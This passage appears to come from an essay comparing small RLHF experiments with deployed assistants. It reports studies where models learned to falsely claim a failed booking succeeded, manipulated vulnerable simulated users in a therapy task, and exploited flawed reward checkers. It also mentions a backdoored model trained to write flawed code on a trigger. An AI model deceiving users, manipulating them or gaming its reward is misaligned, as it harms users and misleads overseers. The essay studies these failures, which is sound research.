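- what the reward model and the raters can see;
- whether the policy can earn a high reward honestly;
- the KL divergence that training reaches;
- who or what supplies the labels;
- the variety of prompts;
- what the starting model can already do.

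The original reading experiment is a poor match on the first two points for an assistant that answers questions about a document it has in full. It may be a closer match for questions that the assistant cannot answer and the rater cannot check. A company's training data probably contains some of these questions, but outsiders don't know how many.

The source of the labels matters because users and paid annotators make different mistakes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs up and down from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, but the user could not see the failure. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. Such behaviour appeared within a few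 rounds, even though the model had started with ordinary safety training. Carroll also co-wrote the re-examination, so he takes the risk seriously despite having criticised the experiment re-examined there.

The researchers acknowledge that their simulated feedback does not represent users in general, though they find it plausible for some minorities of users. They therefore repeated a therapy-style task with only 2% of users open to manipulation. The model learned to recognise those users from their background details and encourage their harmful wishes, but behaved normally with everyone else.

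This also shows why the variety of prompts affects the measured size of an effect. If 2% of users are vulnerable and a model misbehaves with all of them and nobody else, the rate is 100% in a test that simulates only vulnerable users and 2% across all users. A developer who saw only the overall rate could underestimate the harm, and a reader who saw only the narrow test could think the misbehavior is fifty times more common than it is. OpenAI's goblins were similarly concentrated in conversations with one personality.

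The starting model matters because a policy can exploit only the flaws it comes across. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, mostly rule-based checkers and AI judges. They conclude that whether the policy can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs. In one set of arithmetic experiments they describe, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the checker instead wrongly accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a flaw that was rewarded only half the time. The damage depended on how much a trigger raised the reward and how often the model already produced it.

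Similar models can also respond very differently to the same kind of error. Gupta and Joshi report a study that reversed the reward on a random share of mathematics questions. With 40% of the questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a test, compared with 75.9% with none reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed. In *Mirage or Method?* (2026), Wu and colleagues found that many surprising results in reinforcement learning appear only when the starting model already suits the task well, while standard training works across a wider range of models and tasks. A surprising result from one model is therefore weak evidence about other models until someone repeats it on them.

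A method that detects a problem in one model may not work on another. Wen and colleagues cite a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 to spot flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them when it saw a trigger. That detector scored 99.3% on a scale where 50% is guessing. Wen and colleagues' modified version also worked well on that model, but it was little better than guessing on programs from their own RLHF model.

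### Testing the list on the film-review GPT-2

The film-review tutorial differs from a deployed assistant in nearly every one of these respects.

| Condition | Film-review GPT-2 | Deployed assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What the reward can see | everything it needs, because the tone is in the text | the answer, but often not the facts that would settle whether it is true |
| Honest success | easy, by writing a favourable review | possible on many prompts but not all |
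| KL divergence | probably below the tutorial's target | depends on the recipe, and companies seldom publish it |
| Labels | positive or negative labels on old reviews | people's comparisons, AI judgements and sometimes users' ratings |
| Prompts | openings of film reviews | almost any request |
| Starting model | 124 million parameters, with little ability to argue a case | able to argue persuasively and often to use tools |

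Even with equal KL divergence, the two runs would not be equivalent, because the divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the contributions from its tokens. A total of 6 nats averages 0.4 nats per token in a 15-token continuation, which is a large change to the model's predictions, but only 0.02 nats per token in a 300-token answer, which is a slight one.

None of the tutorial's figures, including the number of steps it takes for the reward to rise, is a sensible estimate for an assistant. But the policy that wrote "good one good to good" does show that training GPT-2 against a score for tone does nothing to protect coherence, and that reward hacking can occur even when an honest way to score well is available. The film-review experiment cannot show a model misleading its raters about hidden facts, because its reward depends only on the visible text. It also cannot show flattery, because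 the model has no user.

A researcher can learn more from a small RLHF experiment by changing one condition at a time to bring it closer to production. For example, they could add a second reward for coherence, broaden the prompts, or replace the classifier with a reward model trained on people's comparisons of the policy's own text. If the unwanted behaviour shrinks with each change, it is probably less severe in a deployed assistant than in the original experiment. If it persists or grows, researchers have more reason to look for it and measure it in a deployed model.
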